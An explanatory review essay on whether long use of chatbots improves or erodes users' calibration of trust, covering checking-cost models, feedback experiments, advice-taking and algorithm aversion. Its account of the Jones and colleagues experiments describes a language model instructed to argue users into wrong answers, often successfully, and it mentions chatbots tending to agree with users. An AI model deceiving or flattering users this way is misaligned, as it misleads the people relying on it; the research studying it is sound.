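# Whether Experience with Chatbots Improves or Erodes Users' Calibration

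## What calibration means for a chatbot user and how use could change it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false. The large language models behind them generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a false answer (a "hallucination") can read exactly like a true one. Anyone who uses a chatbot for long forms a rough idea of how often it is right, and that idea affects how much of its output they check. Calibration is how closely that idea matches how often the chatbot is actually right. Researchers have only partial answers about whether months of use improve or worsen this match. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work on pilots, control-room operators and other people who supervise automatic machinery.

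### Trust, reliance and checking

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that older work, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For a chatbot, it is enough to define trust as the user's expectation that its answers will be right. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it, whatever the user thinks of it. Verification, or checking, is any step a user takes to test an answer before using it, such as opening the cited source or redoing the sum.

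Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Someone may also think poorly of a system but have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Users conflate trust and reliance. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer has to be correct. The chatbot's accuracy does not depend on how the user will use the answer, so this person is adjusting how much assurance they want before relying on it.

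Researchers also blur this distinction. Many treat how often people follow an AI's suggestions as a measure of both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, a practice that *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises. Others use a general trust questionnaire. But calibration is a relation between trust and performance, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses, so a trust score without an accuracy figure cannot show whether the trust is too high. Fairly few studies measure appropriate reliance objectively. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22, of which 20 had tested novices, so these studies are a weak basis for conclusions about experienced users.

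### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest measure of calibration is the overconfidence gap, in percentage points:

**overconfidence gap = average confidence in the answers (%) − share of the answers that are right (%)**

If a user gives a chatbot's answers a 90% chance of being right on average, and 80% of them are right, the gap is 10 points. A negative gap means underconfidence. Because the gap is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of arithmetic questions, and a user who asks equal numbers of each expects 80% throughout. The gap is zero, but the user is underconfident about history and overconfident about arithmetic. This user lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies with what each part of a system can do.

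Discrimination is a separate ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Someone who assigns 80% confidence to every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Models can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) works through a case in which a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, but using them to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its valid answers.

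Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, sets out the two rates a researcher needs to detect it: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

### One user, a year apart

These quantities can move in different directions in the same person. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions, then another 100 a year later, after the company has replaced the model with a better one. Checking a wrong answer reveals the error 70% of the time, and for simplicity, the user is equally likely to check right and wrong answers.

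| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80 | 92 |
| Answers the user expects to be right | 90 | 95 |
| Overconfidence gap | 10 points | 3 points |
| Answers the user checks | 40% | 15% |
| Errors caught | 5.6 of 20 (28%) | 0.8 of 8 (about 10%) |
| Errors accepted | 14.4 | 7.2 |

Researchers could reach different but accurate conclusions about the same user, depending on what they measured. One who measured only checking would report a steep decline in vigilance, and one who measured trust would report an increase. One who had the right answers would find that calibration had much improved and that half as many errors went unnoticed, but also that the user now caught about one error in ten, down from more than one in four.

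The user need not have learned anything, either. Their expectation rose by 5 points, away from the model's initial accuracy of 80%, and the gap closed because the model improved by 12 points. Discrimination could also change the result, even if the gap and the number of checks stayed the same. If the 15 checks in the later period included all eight wrong answers, the user would catch 5.6 of them and accept only 2.4.

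### When a check is worth making

Checking costs time, so the right amount of it is rarely "everything". A check pays when

**chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking**

Suppose a check takes two minutes and an undetected error takes 20 minutes to fix later. With the older model in the table, the left-hand side is 0.20 × 0.70 × 20, or 2.8 minutes, so checking saves time. With the newer model it is 1.1 minutes, which is less than the check takes. A perfectly calibrated user would therefore have stopped checking answers of this kind during the year, so less checking does not by itself indicate worse calibration.

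But people act on the error rate they expect. The user in the table at first expected 10 errors in 100, which makes a check look worth 1.4 minutes, and so would have skipped checks that save time overall. Later they expect 5 and skip the checks, which is right at these stakes. If an error lost them 45 minutes, they would again be wrong to skip, because a check would be worth about 2.5 minutes but look worth 1.6. This decision depends on the ratio of real errors to expected ones, which has fallen only from 2 to 1.6, while the overconfidence gap has fallen by more than two-thirds. When models are very accurate, users with a gap of only a point or two may still expect half as many errors as there are.

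The idea that people weigh costs and benefits in this way comes from behavioural economics. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply it to AI advice, and note that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller formal version, in which the gain from catching an error also depends on whether the worker can then do the task correctly and how long that takes. In their model, a small difference in someone's ability to spot errors can move them from checking to not checking at all, even without any bias or false belief. A worker who sensibly skips a check may also be costing their employer money, because the employer bears losses that the worker does not.

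*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check as well as whether to check. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that was missed takes 600, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To establish with 95% confidence that a model is that good, the worker would need 352 checked drafts of the same kind without a single error, far more than most people gather before they check less carefully. In this model, underestimating the error rate tenfold can add 33.5 minutes per task once the missed errors have to be dealt with, compared with about seven minutes for overestimating it tenfold. Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers whose instructions stated the costs explicitly, so the figures describe what a checker minimising total time would do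 and are not evidence of how people behave.

Even such a checker lets errors through. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives the example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, in a setting where the best available policy is to accept its answers unchecked. A user with exactly correct beliefs will follow that policy and accept some bad answers, so counting accepted errors can't replace measuring beliefs. Similarly, calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* was designed to set such a standard, using people monitoring a flight simulation. The best monitoring strategy calculated in that study did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In Lijo's model the best strategy does depend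 on reliability, so how a given user is judged can depend on which standard the researcher adopts.

### Two accounts of what use does

On the optimistic account, using a chatbot gives people evidence of how accurate it is. Code fails to run, a cited article turns out not to exist, or a colleague spots a wrong date, and the user's expectation of the chatbot's accuracy gradually moves closer to its actual accuracy. This account depends on users regularly getting ground-truth feedback, which means learning from outside the conversation whether an answer was right. Users might also learn where a chatbot tends to fail by forming folk theories, which are informal beliefs about how the system works, drawn from use or hearsay.

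In the pessimistic account, each answer that users don't check leaves them a little more confident, even if it is wrong, because it reads well and causes no visible trouble. Biswas builds this into a simulation of people who repeatedly choose between working alone, accepting an AI answer and checking it. Simulated users who check an answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked receive a weaker signal that is biased in the AI's favour. This difference is an assumption, so experiments are needed to show whether real users learn this way.

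The user in the table shows how far evidence could mislead someone who pays attention to it. At first, 40 checks turn up 5.6 errors. From the checked answers alone, the user would estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 86% when it is 80%, because the checks miss three errors in ten. If they also counted every unchecked answer as right, they would estimate 94%. A year later, the same two methods give 94% and 99% when the true accuracy is 92%, and the user now finds less than one error in a hundred answers. As the user trusts the chatbot more, they check less and so see less of the evidence that could correct their trust.

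Neither account is obviously wrong about real users. Of the 187 ChatGPT users whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed in the winter of 2024–25, 68% had encountered hallucinations and 14% could not tell whether they had. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large one. People who had already allowed for errors would be expected to report no change, but so would people who dismissed the errors. The survey did not compare users' expectations with the chatbot's accuracy, so its results cannot be used to distinguish these groups.

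### Where users start

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of users' initial calibration. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and UC Irvine (2025) summarized it as showing that people generally overestimate the accuracy of large language models. Across the main experiments, 301 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

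With the models' ordinary explanations, people were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, often giving high probabilities to answers that were much less likely to be right. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was barely above chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discrimination. This gives some support to the pessimistic account, because length is a cue that users encounter in every conversation. Wording that admitted doubt lowered confidence, so people did respond to cues, but few of the cues in an ordinary answer were informative.

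It is harder to say how large the overconfidence is today. The researchers chose questions to spread evenly across the models' levels of confidence, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant with a fair idea of how chatbots do on everyday questions would have looked overconfident on this set. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones make fewer mistakes. I would put more weight on the weak discrimination, which depends less directly on how many errors the set contained. Each participant took part in only one session, so the study provides a starting point but doesn't measure change over time.

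### What each kind of study can show

"Experience" has at least three meanings in this literature. In experiments it usually means repeated trials in one sitting, perhaps 40 questions in half an hour. In surveys it tends to mean frequency of use. It can also mean tenure, which is how long, or for how many sessions, a person has used a system. Someone who started using a chatbot three weeks ago and uses it hourly has high frequency but short tenure. Tenure with one product can also understate a person's experience with chatbots in general. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82% of the active users who gave complete answers to its survey had used two or more chatbots.

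Only in experiments do researchers routinely control the accuracy of the answers and assign people to conditions at random, so experiments can show, for example, that feedback causes a change in belief. But they are mostly short, the tasks are seldom the participants' own, and a wrong answer has few consequences. Cross-sectional surveys question different people once. They cover many people and ordinary use, but differences between experienced and new users may have existed before either group used a chatbot. Panel studies follow the same people over time and can show that an individual's trust or checking changed. However, companies may well have changed the model in the meantime, and a panel study that never scores the answers can't show whether trust matched their accuracy. Usage logs record what people typed and when, which makes it easy to measure how long they have used a chatbot. But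 logs don't record what users expected or whether they looked something up in another tab.

Selection complicates all comparisons between newcomers and veterans, because people who distrust a tool tend to stop using it or never start. Suppose 100 people take up a chatbot that is right 85% of the time. Half expect it to be right 95% of the time and half expect 75%, so the average expectation is 85%. Within a year, 30 of the doubters give up. The remaining 70 expect 89% on average, so a survey would find them overconfident by 4 points even though nobody had changed their mind. In a group that started out overconfident on average, the departure of disappointed users who had expected too much could make the rest look better calibrated, even if nobody who stayed had learned anything.

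Real data show signs of this. The few non-users in the survey by Ryser and colleagues gave mistrust as one of their reasons for staying away. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 76% of Claude's users rank it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of people who know of it but do not use it, and calls the difference an "experiential lift". Experience may explain some of the difference, but people who already thought well of Claude were presumably also more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. The trust it measured was also largely about the handling of sensitive information. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, acknowledges the selection problem in its own analysis of usage logs, where people who signed up a year earlier and have since left do not appear.

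Bad experiences do not drive everyone away. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes many users who had experienced consequential failures and explicitly rejected them as a reason to use AI less. Long-term users therefore include people who were not put off by errors as well as people who encountered few. To tell who learned, who quit and who carried on regardless, a study would have to record people's expectations at the start, score the answers, and keep surveying people after they quit.

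## How much users learn from seeing answers turn out right or wrong

The optimistic account depends on users finding out how a chatbot's answers turned out. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a rule in which each outcome shifts the expectation by a fraction of the surprise:

**new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)**

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a user expects 90% of answers to be right and has a learning rate of 0.2. A right answer raises the expectation to 92%, and a wrong one lowers it to 72%. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the many small gains roughly cancel the occasional large loss, and the expectation stays around 90%. If the chatbot is right less often, the losses outweigh the gains and the expectation falls. But the rule can't update the expectation when the user doesn't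 find out whether an answer was right.

### What prompt feedback can teach

People can learn quickly from immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task in which an AI chose which colour of dot was more common in a brief animation and stated its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

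Over about nine minutes, accuracy at this judgement rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. People did about as well when the AI systematically overstated its confidence (55% to 87%) or understated it (62% to 88%). Calibration also improved, as the share of answers that people accepted at each level of stated confidence moved closer to the share that were right. People struggled most with an AI that was more often right when it sounded less sure. Average accuracy with that AI rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants never did much better than guessing.

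Judging which answers are right is harder for chatbot users than it was for participants in the dot task. The task's confidence score separated right from wrong so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of answers correctly. Few cues in a chatbot's prose are nearly as informative, and few users get feedback on 50 answers in nine minutes.

### Five conversations with a right or wrong assistant

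*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with real conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for a particular answer, which could be right or wrong.

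In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. It sided with the participant's original answer in two of them and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Participants in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after every conversation. The others went straight to the next question.

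The table gives the share of people who adopted the assistant's answer on the last question, which is a measure of reliance. Nobody had to estimate the probability that the assistant was right, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about calibration. They show whether people rely on the assistant more when it is more accurate.

| Experiment | People | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
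|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 106 | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 97 | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI adviser | 140 | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: feedback, human adviser | 123 | 51% | 45% | – |

The designs of the first two experiments differ only in feedback. People who got feedback followed an assistant with a perfect record much more than one that had been wrong four times out of four, while the record made no difference to people who got none. But Jones and colleagues ran these experiments at different times, so the participants could have differed in some other way. In Experiment 3, they therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. (About half of the students had conversations with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.) They also made it much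 harder for the assistant to persuade students on the last question, by having it argue for the wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer for an assistant that had been right so far, against 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hints showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 25% against 6% with feedback and 19% against 16% without. People seem to have learned from feedback whether the source was worth following, and conversation was more persuasive than hints.

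The 61% in Experiment 1 is high for students who had just watched the assistant fail four times in a row, but the last question was the one each student was least sure about, and people who are nearly guessing will often switch anyway. The researchers put the chance rate at 40% on average, so the assistant gained about 21 points over chance. On the fourth question, which the students had answered confidently, they switched to its answer in only 35% of disagreements. The students had learned that the assistant was unreliable, but their trust had fallen further than their reliance. They rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it on the last question, when they had little else to go on.

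Even when feedback worked, it taught people about the assistant in general, not whether a particular answer was true. On the last question in Experiment 1, 82% accepted the assistant's answer when it was false and 76% when it was true. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded 96% of people to accept a false answer. Trusting a source that has always been right isn't unreasonable, but this result shows how calibration can improve without better discrimination between true and false answers. Only people who were already confident resisted false answers more than true ones. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that arguing for the truth made the assistant about 1 point more persuasive with someone who was 50% confident, and about 17 points more persuasive with someone who was 90% confident.

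### Whether trust only falls

In Experiment 1, users sided with the always-right assistant in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% by the fourth. This looks like a gain in trust, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

Confirmed successes changed students' reliance on the assistant less than confirmed failures did, partly because reliance had little room to rise. Students in Experiment 2, who got no feedback, followed the assistant about 90% of the time on the last question. A confirmed perfect record raised that rate by only 5 points, while a confirmed record of failure lowered it by 28. The learning rule above predicts a similar imbalance even if people are equally open to good and bad news, because a success hardly surprises someone who already expects one.

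Reliance did go up where it had room to rise. In Experiment 3, 38% of students followed the always-right assistant without being told it was right, and 67% did so after seeing its answers confirmed. This 29-point gain was about as large as the 27-point drop for the always-wrong assistant. Students were randomly assigned to the two groups, with roughly 50 in each, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

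Jones and colleagues designed Experiment 4 to settle the matter with a test they had specified in advance. Success for a consistently right AI rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which was not statistically significant. But they acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the adviser was defending the correct answer in 80% of the first disagreements and only about half of the last ones. A fairer comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%, though the evidence for it weakened when they used a broader baseline. "Starts high" is well supported, but "lost rather than gained" is too strong as a general rule because it describes questions on which people were ready to defer from the outset.

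When a chatbot is mostly accurate, the trust users gain from seeing right answers may matter more than the trust they lose from seeing wrong ones. Feedback showing that the chatbot is usually right makes people more likely to follow it, including when it is wrong.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Earlier research on advice suggests that people can learn something about an adviser without ever seeing the answers. They can notice how often the adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors on two-choice questions are independent, then

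**rate of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)**

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. Agreement is therefore a weak signal of the adviser's accuracy, and it gets stronger if the person gives more weight to disagreements on questions where they felt sure.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with computer-generated advisers on a dot-counting task. In the first experiment, 46 people made 500 judgements each, and more accurate advisers influenced them more, with or without feedback. A second experiment, with another 46 people, separated the advisers' accuracy from how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy did not affect these ratings,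 although it still slightly affected how far the advice moved them. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most.

Learning from right and wrong answers also takes time. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose between two computerised advisers on the dates of historical events, after 15 questions with each. One adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 59%. People who had received feedback chose the better adviser 67% of the time, while those who had not chose it 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and one whose answers stayed close to the participant's own, people with feedback picked the agreeable one 17% of the time, compared with 51% for people without feedback.

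These results help explain why the students in Experiments 2 and 3 learned so little. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had got half of them wrong and the assistant agreed with the student on half. When *a* is 50%, the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy, so agreement carried no information about the assistant's accuracy. The researchers recognise that this may have blocked one way people could otherwise learn. Their result therefore applies most clearly to people whose own knowledge is no guide, and it doesn't show that experts asking about their own field learn nothing without feedback.

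Still, ordinary users may not learn much this way. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and chatbots tend to go along with what a user says, which breaks the assumption of independence. People's confidence can also be a poor guide. On these tricky questions, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. And spotting an error doesn't always change someone's view of its source. In Experiment 2, students sided with the always-wrong assistant in only 53% of their early disagreements with it, against 83% for the always-right one. This suggests that many noticed its errors at the time, yet they followed it just as readily on the last question.

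### Human advisers and the reasons for errors

In Experiment 4, with 386 American adults recruited online, some participants got their advice from another participant who, like the AI, was told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all the conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and humans 65%. A good record also helped the AI far more. An AI that had always been right won 90% of the last disagreements, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the same difference in record raised the rate only from 45% to 51%.

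This result may reflect the weakness of the human advisers rather than a special faith in machines. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly afterwards. The human advisers were not experts, and they often had to defend an answer they did not believe. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they had the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for the AI. A participant who learned that such an adviser was right could reasonably put it down to luck. The experiment compares a fluent model with untrained strangers, so it is weak evidence of how people would learn from a doctor or a colleague.

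Feedback also did not make clear to students why an assistant was wrong. After Experiment 1, students rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser had made honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The averages for the always-wrong assistant were 5.7 and 5.9, so students found the two explanations about equally plausible, although the second was the true one. Four errors are weak evidence for telling them apart, since an adviser guessing on two-choice questions would get four in a row wrong about 6% of the time. The distinction matters for deciding what to do next, because an assistant that makes honest mistakes on one subject may still be useful on another, while one set up to mislead the user could be right on small matters and wrong on important ones.

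### Warnings and observed cases

If feedback is scarce, a company might instead tell users about a system's weaknesses or show them examples of its output. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested both approaches with 418 British adults, using an image classifier rather than a chatbot. The classifier scores photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. One group began with no examples, and three others saw high-confidence results, low-confidence results or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a great deal. Everyone then rated 15 cases.

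People who received the warning rated their trust in the individual predictions about 6 points higher than people who had seen no examples, and also gave higher estimates of accuracy. The examples themselves may explain this, since the warned group did not differ reliably from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, though the warning's candour may also have been reassuring. The researchers found no effect on general trust in the system, which participants reported on a questionnaire at the end, after allowing for earlier differences between people.

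The researchers also found no improvement in calibration over the 15 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their statistical models of calibration over time did not produce usable estimates. More importantly, participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

The researchers argue that the cases mattered more than the introduction, since the particular set of 15 that a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their case-by-case trust and the system's performance. Much of this effect probably comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone trusts the system at 70%, people who see a set with 80% accuracy will be 10 points too low, and people who see one with 60% accuracy will be 10 points too high. The set will then explain all the variation in the gap, even though nobody has adjusted their trust in response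 to the cases. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

### From five questions to months of use

The chatbot experiments differ greatly from everyday use. Jones and colleagues held all five conversations in one session, and in Experiment 1 the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. The students in the first three experiments came from one university, and nobody earned a reward for correct answers. The researchers also chose questions based on each person's confidence, which made some disagreements unusually easy to win and others unusually hard. GPT-4.5 occasionally abandoned a false answer it was supposed to defend, which lowered the persuasion figures. Participants presumably also had expectations from earlier chatbot use, which four new answers might not change much.

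The assistant is the least realistic part of the experiment. A commercial chatbot is not normally trying to talk its user into a preassigned answer, and none is wrong every time. This makes users' failure to learn without feedback more striking, because the difference between 0% and 100% accuracy should be the easiest to notice. But their success with feedback may not carry over to the smaller differences that matter now. Over 100 answers, a model that is right 95% of the time will make five errors on average, and one that is right 98% of the time will make two, but the weaker model will make two or fewer about 12% of the time. A user who was told promptly whether each answer was right could still easily mistake one model for the other.

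In practice, users seldom get such complete feedback. Programmers come closest, because someone who runs a chatbot's code may see within seconds that it crashes. But code can also run and give the wrong result. If 80 programs in 100 are correct, 12 crash and 8 run with a hidden fault, a programmer who judges only by crashes will come to expect 88% to be right. Automated tests reduce this overestimate by exposing some of the hidden faults.

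Users find out much later, if at all, whether advice about diet, money or careers was right. Jones and colleagues point out that such outcomes also have many causes. A job applicant who used a chatbot's cover letter and heard nothing back can't tell whether the letter was at fault, and a person whose headaches stop after a change of diet might have recovered anyway. Disputes between friends and political questions may never have a decisive answer. By contrast, a reliable source will usually settle a historical date in a minute, but only for users who look it up.

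## How beliefs about accuracy carry over between tasks and model versions

A spam filter does one job, so its user has one accuracy figure to learn. A chatbot user might ask for a recipe, a translation, tax advice and computer code in one afternoon, and the chatbot may be much better at some of these than at others. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and a user checks 100 of its answers. The share they find correct will typically be within about 4 percentage points of 80%. If those answers are split evenly among 20 kinds of task, the user has only five for each kind, and the typical error for each kind grows to about 18 points.

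The user also has to judge which questions are similar enough that a chatbot's accuracy on one helps predict its accuracy on another. Human ability is a poor guide because of what researchers call the "jagged frontier", which *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI failing at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. Because users have so little evidence about each task, it makes sense for them to let experience with one inform their expectations of another, at least a little.

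### Learning at half speed

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far people carry beliefs about an assistant's accuracy from one task to another. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant on three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. Each person did ten rounds of every task, in an order that varied between people. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

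The researchers compared these estimates with the Beta-Binomial model, a standard way of applying Bayes' rule to a run of right and wrong outcomes. The model treats a starting belief as a number of imagined past answers, *a* right and *b* wrong. After the user sees *r* right and *w* wrong answers,

**expected accuracy = (a + r) ÷ (a + b + r + w)**

A user who starts with 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures expects 80% of answers to be right. After they see 4 right answers and 6 wrong ones, the totals are 12 and 8, so Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 60%. A user who updates half as much ends at 70%. If the chatbot's real accuracy on this task is 40%, the first user's overestimate has fallen from 40 points to 20, and the second user's to 30.

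How far the belief should move depends on how firmly the user held it. If it rested on 80 imagined successes and 20 failures, the same ten answers would lower it only to about 76%. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked people what accuracy they would expect after one right answer and after one wrong answer. In the model these two figures differ by 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1), so someone with ten imagined answers should give figures about 9 points apart. People moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the model predicted from their own replies. Many replies to the hypothetical questions failed the researchers' quality checks, and the 52% comes from about half of the rounds. Looser rules gave similar results (47% to 49%).

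*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, points out that an average rate can hide whether feedback changed the stated belief at all. The average of about half could come from people who always moved halfway, or from people who responded fully to every second answer and ignored the rest.

Some of the slowness may also have been reasonable. In the grammar task, people judged whether a sentence was correct or incorrect, so an assistant that was right 30% of the time did worse than random guessing. People who had used a real chatbot to fix their grammar had reason to think those ten rounds were unusual.

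### From one task to the next

People whose belief about the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 to 4 points higher. The lower figure comes from an analysis that allows for lasting differences between people, such as how much they trust automation in general. Each extra point on a five-point scale of that trust went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Because the researchers varied the order, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task provides a better test of cause. That accuracy predicted the next starting belief, but not once the analysis included what the person had come to believe, which suggests that experience carried over through belief.

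The half-rate user in the example finished the first task estimating the assistant's accuracy at 70% instead of 80%. If they would otherwise have started the next task at 80%, the carry-over lowers their starting estimate to 76% or 77%. Suppose the assistant is 90% accurate on the new task and gets nine of the first ten answers right. If the user starts at 77%, and that estimate again has the weight of ten imagined answers, they end at about 80%. Without the earlier bad run, they would have ended at 82.5%. The first task therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the 10-point gap between the user's final estimate and the assistant's accuracy.

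Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. I think this standard is too strict, because participants didn't know how the researchers had set the accuracies, and a system's performance on one task is often related to its performance on another. People may still become miscalibrated by carrying over too much when the tasks have little in common.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one topic to another. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated the score of either an AI or another person, and two-thirds of them then saw the real score. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.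 Those paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates on all four topics after the first round, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too low.

By the end, participants rated the AI differently on different topics, but their ratings varied less between topics than its actual scores did. They also expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than a person's, although the actual scores showed a similar pattern for both. A user with these beliefs can learn a chatbot's average accuracy fairly well and still misjudge which answers to check.

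### When errors cut trust sharply

Slow learning seems to conflict with "algorithm aversion", the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran the best-known test of this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

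People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no results. People's own errors were larger than the model's, but seeing them barely changed their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own saw the model do better, but even these people tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

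Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, although the finding is often retold as a story about one visible mistake. In the admissions task, the model missed by about 23 percentile places on average. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, but preferring a worse forecaster was a mistake. A choice between two forecasters can also make a small change in belief look large. Someone who thinks an AI is right 72% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time will switch entirely to their own forecasts if their estimate of the AI's accuracy falls by 3 points.

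People updated slowly when they stated a probability after each answer but lost trust sharply when they chose between an imperfect algorithm and a human alternative, so the two patterns can coexist. Initial expectations probably matter too. Ryser and colleagues found that some ChatGPT users who reported a large loss of trust had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance also started high and fell when feedback exposed failures.

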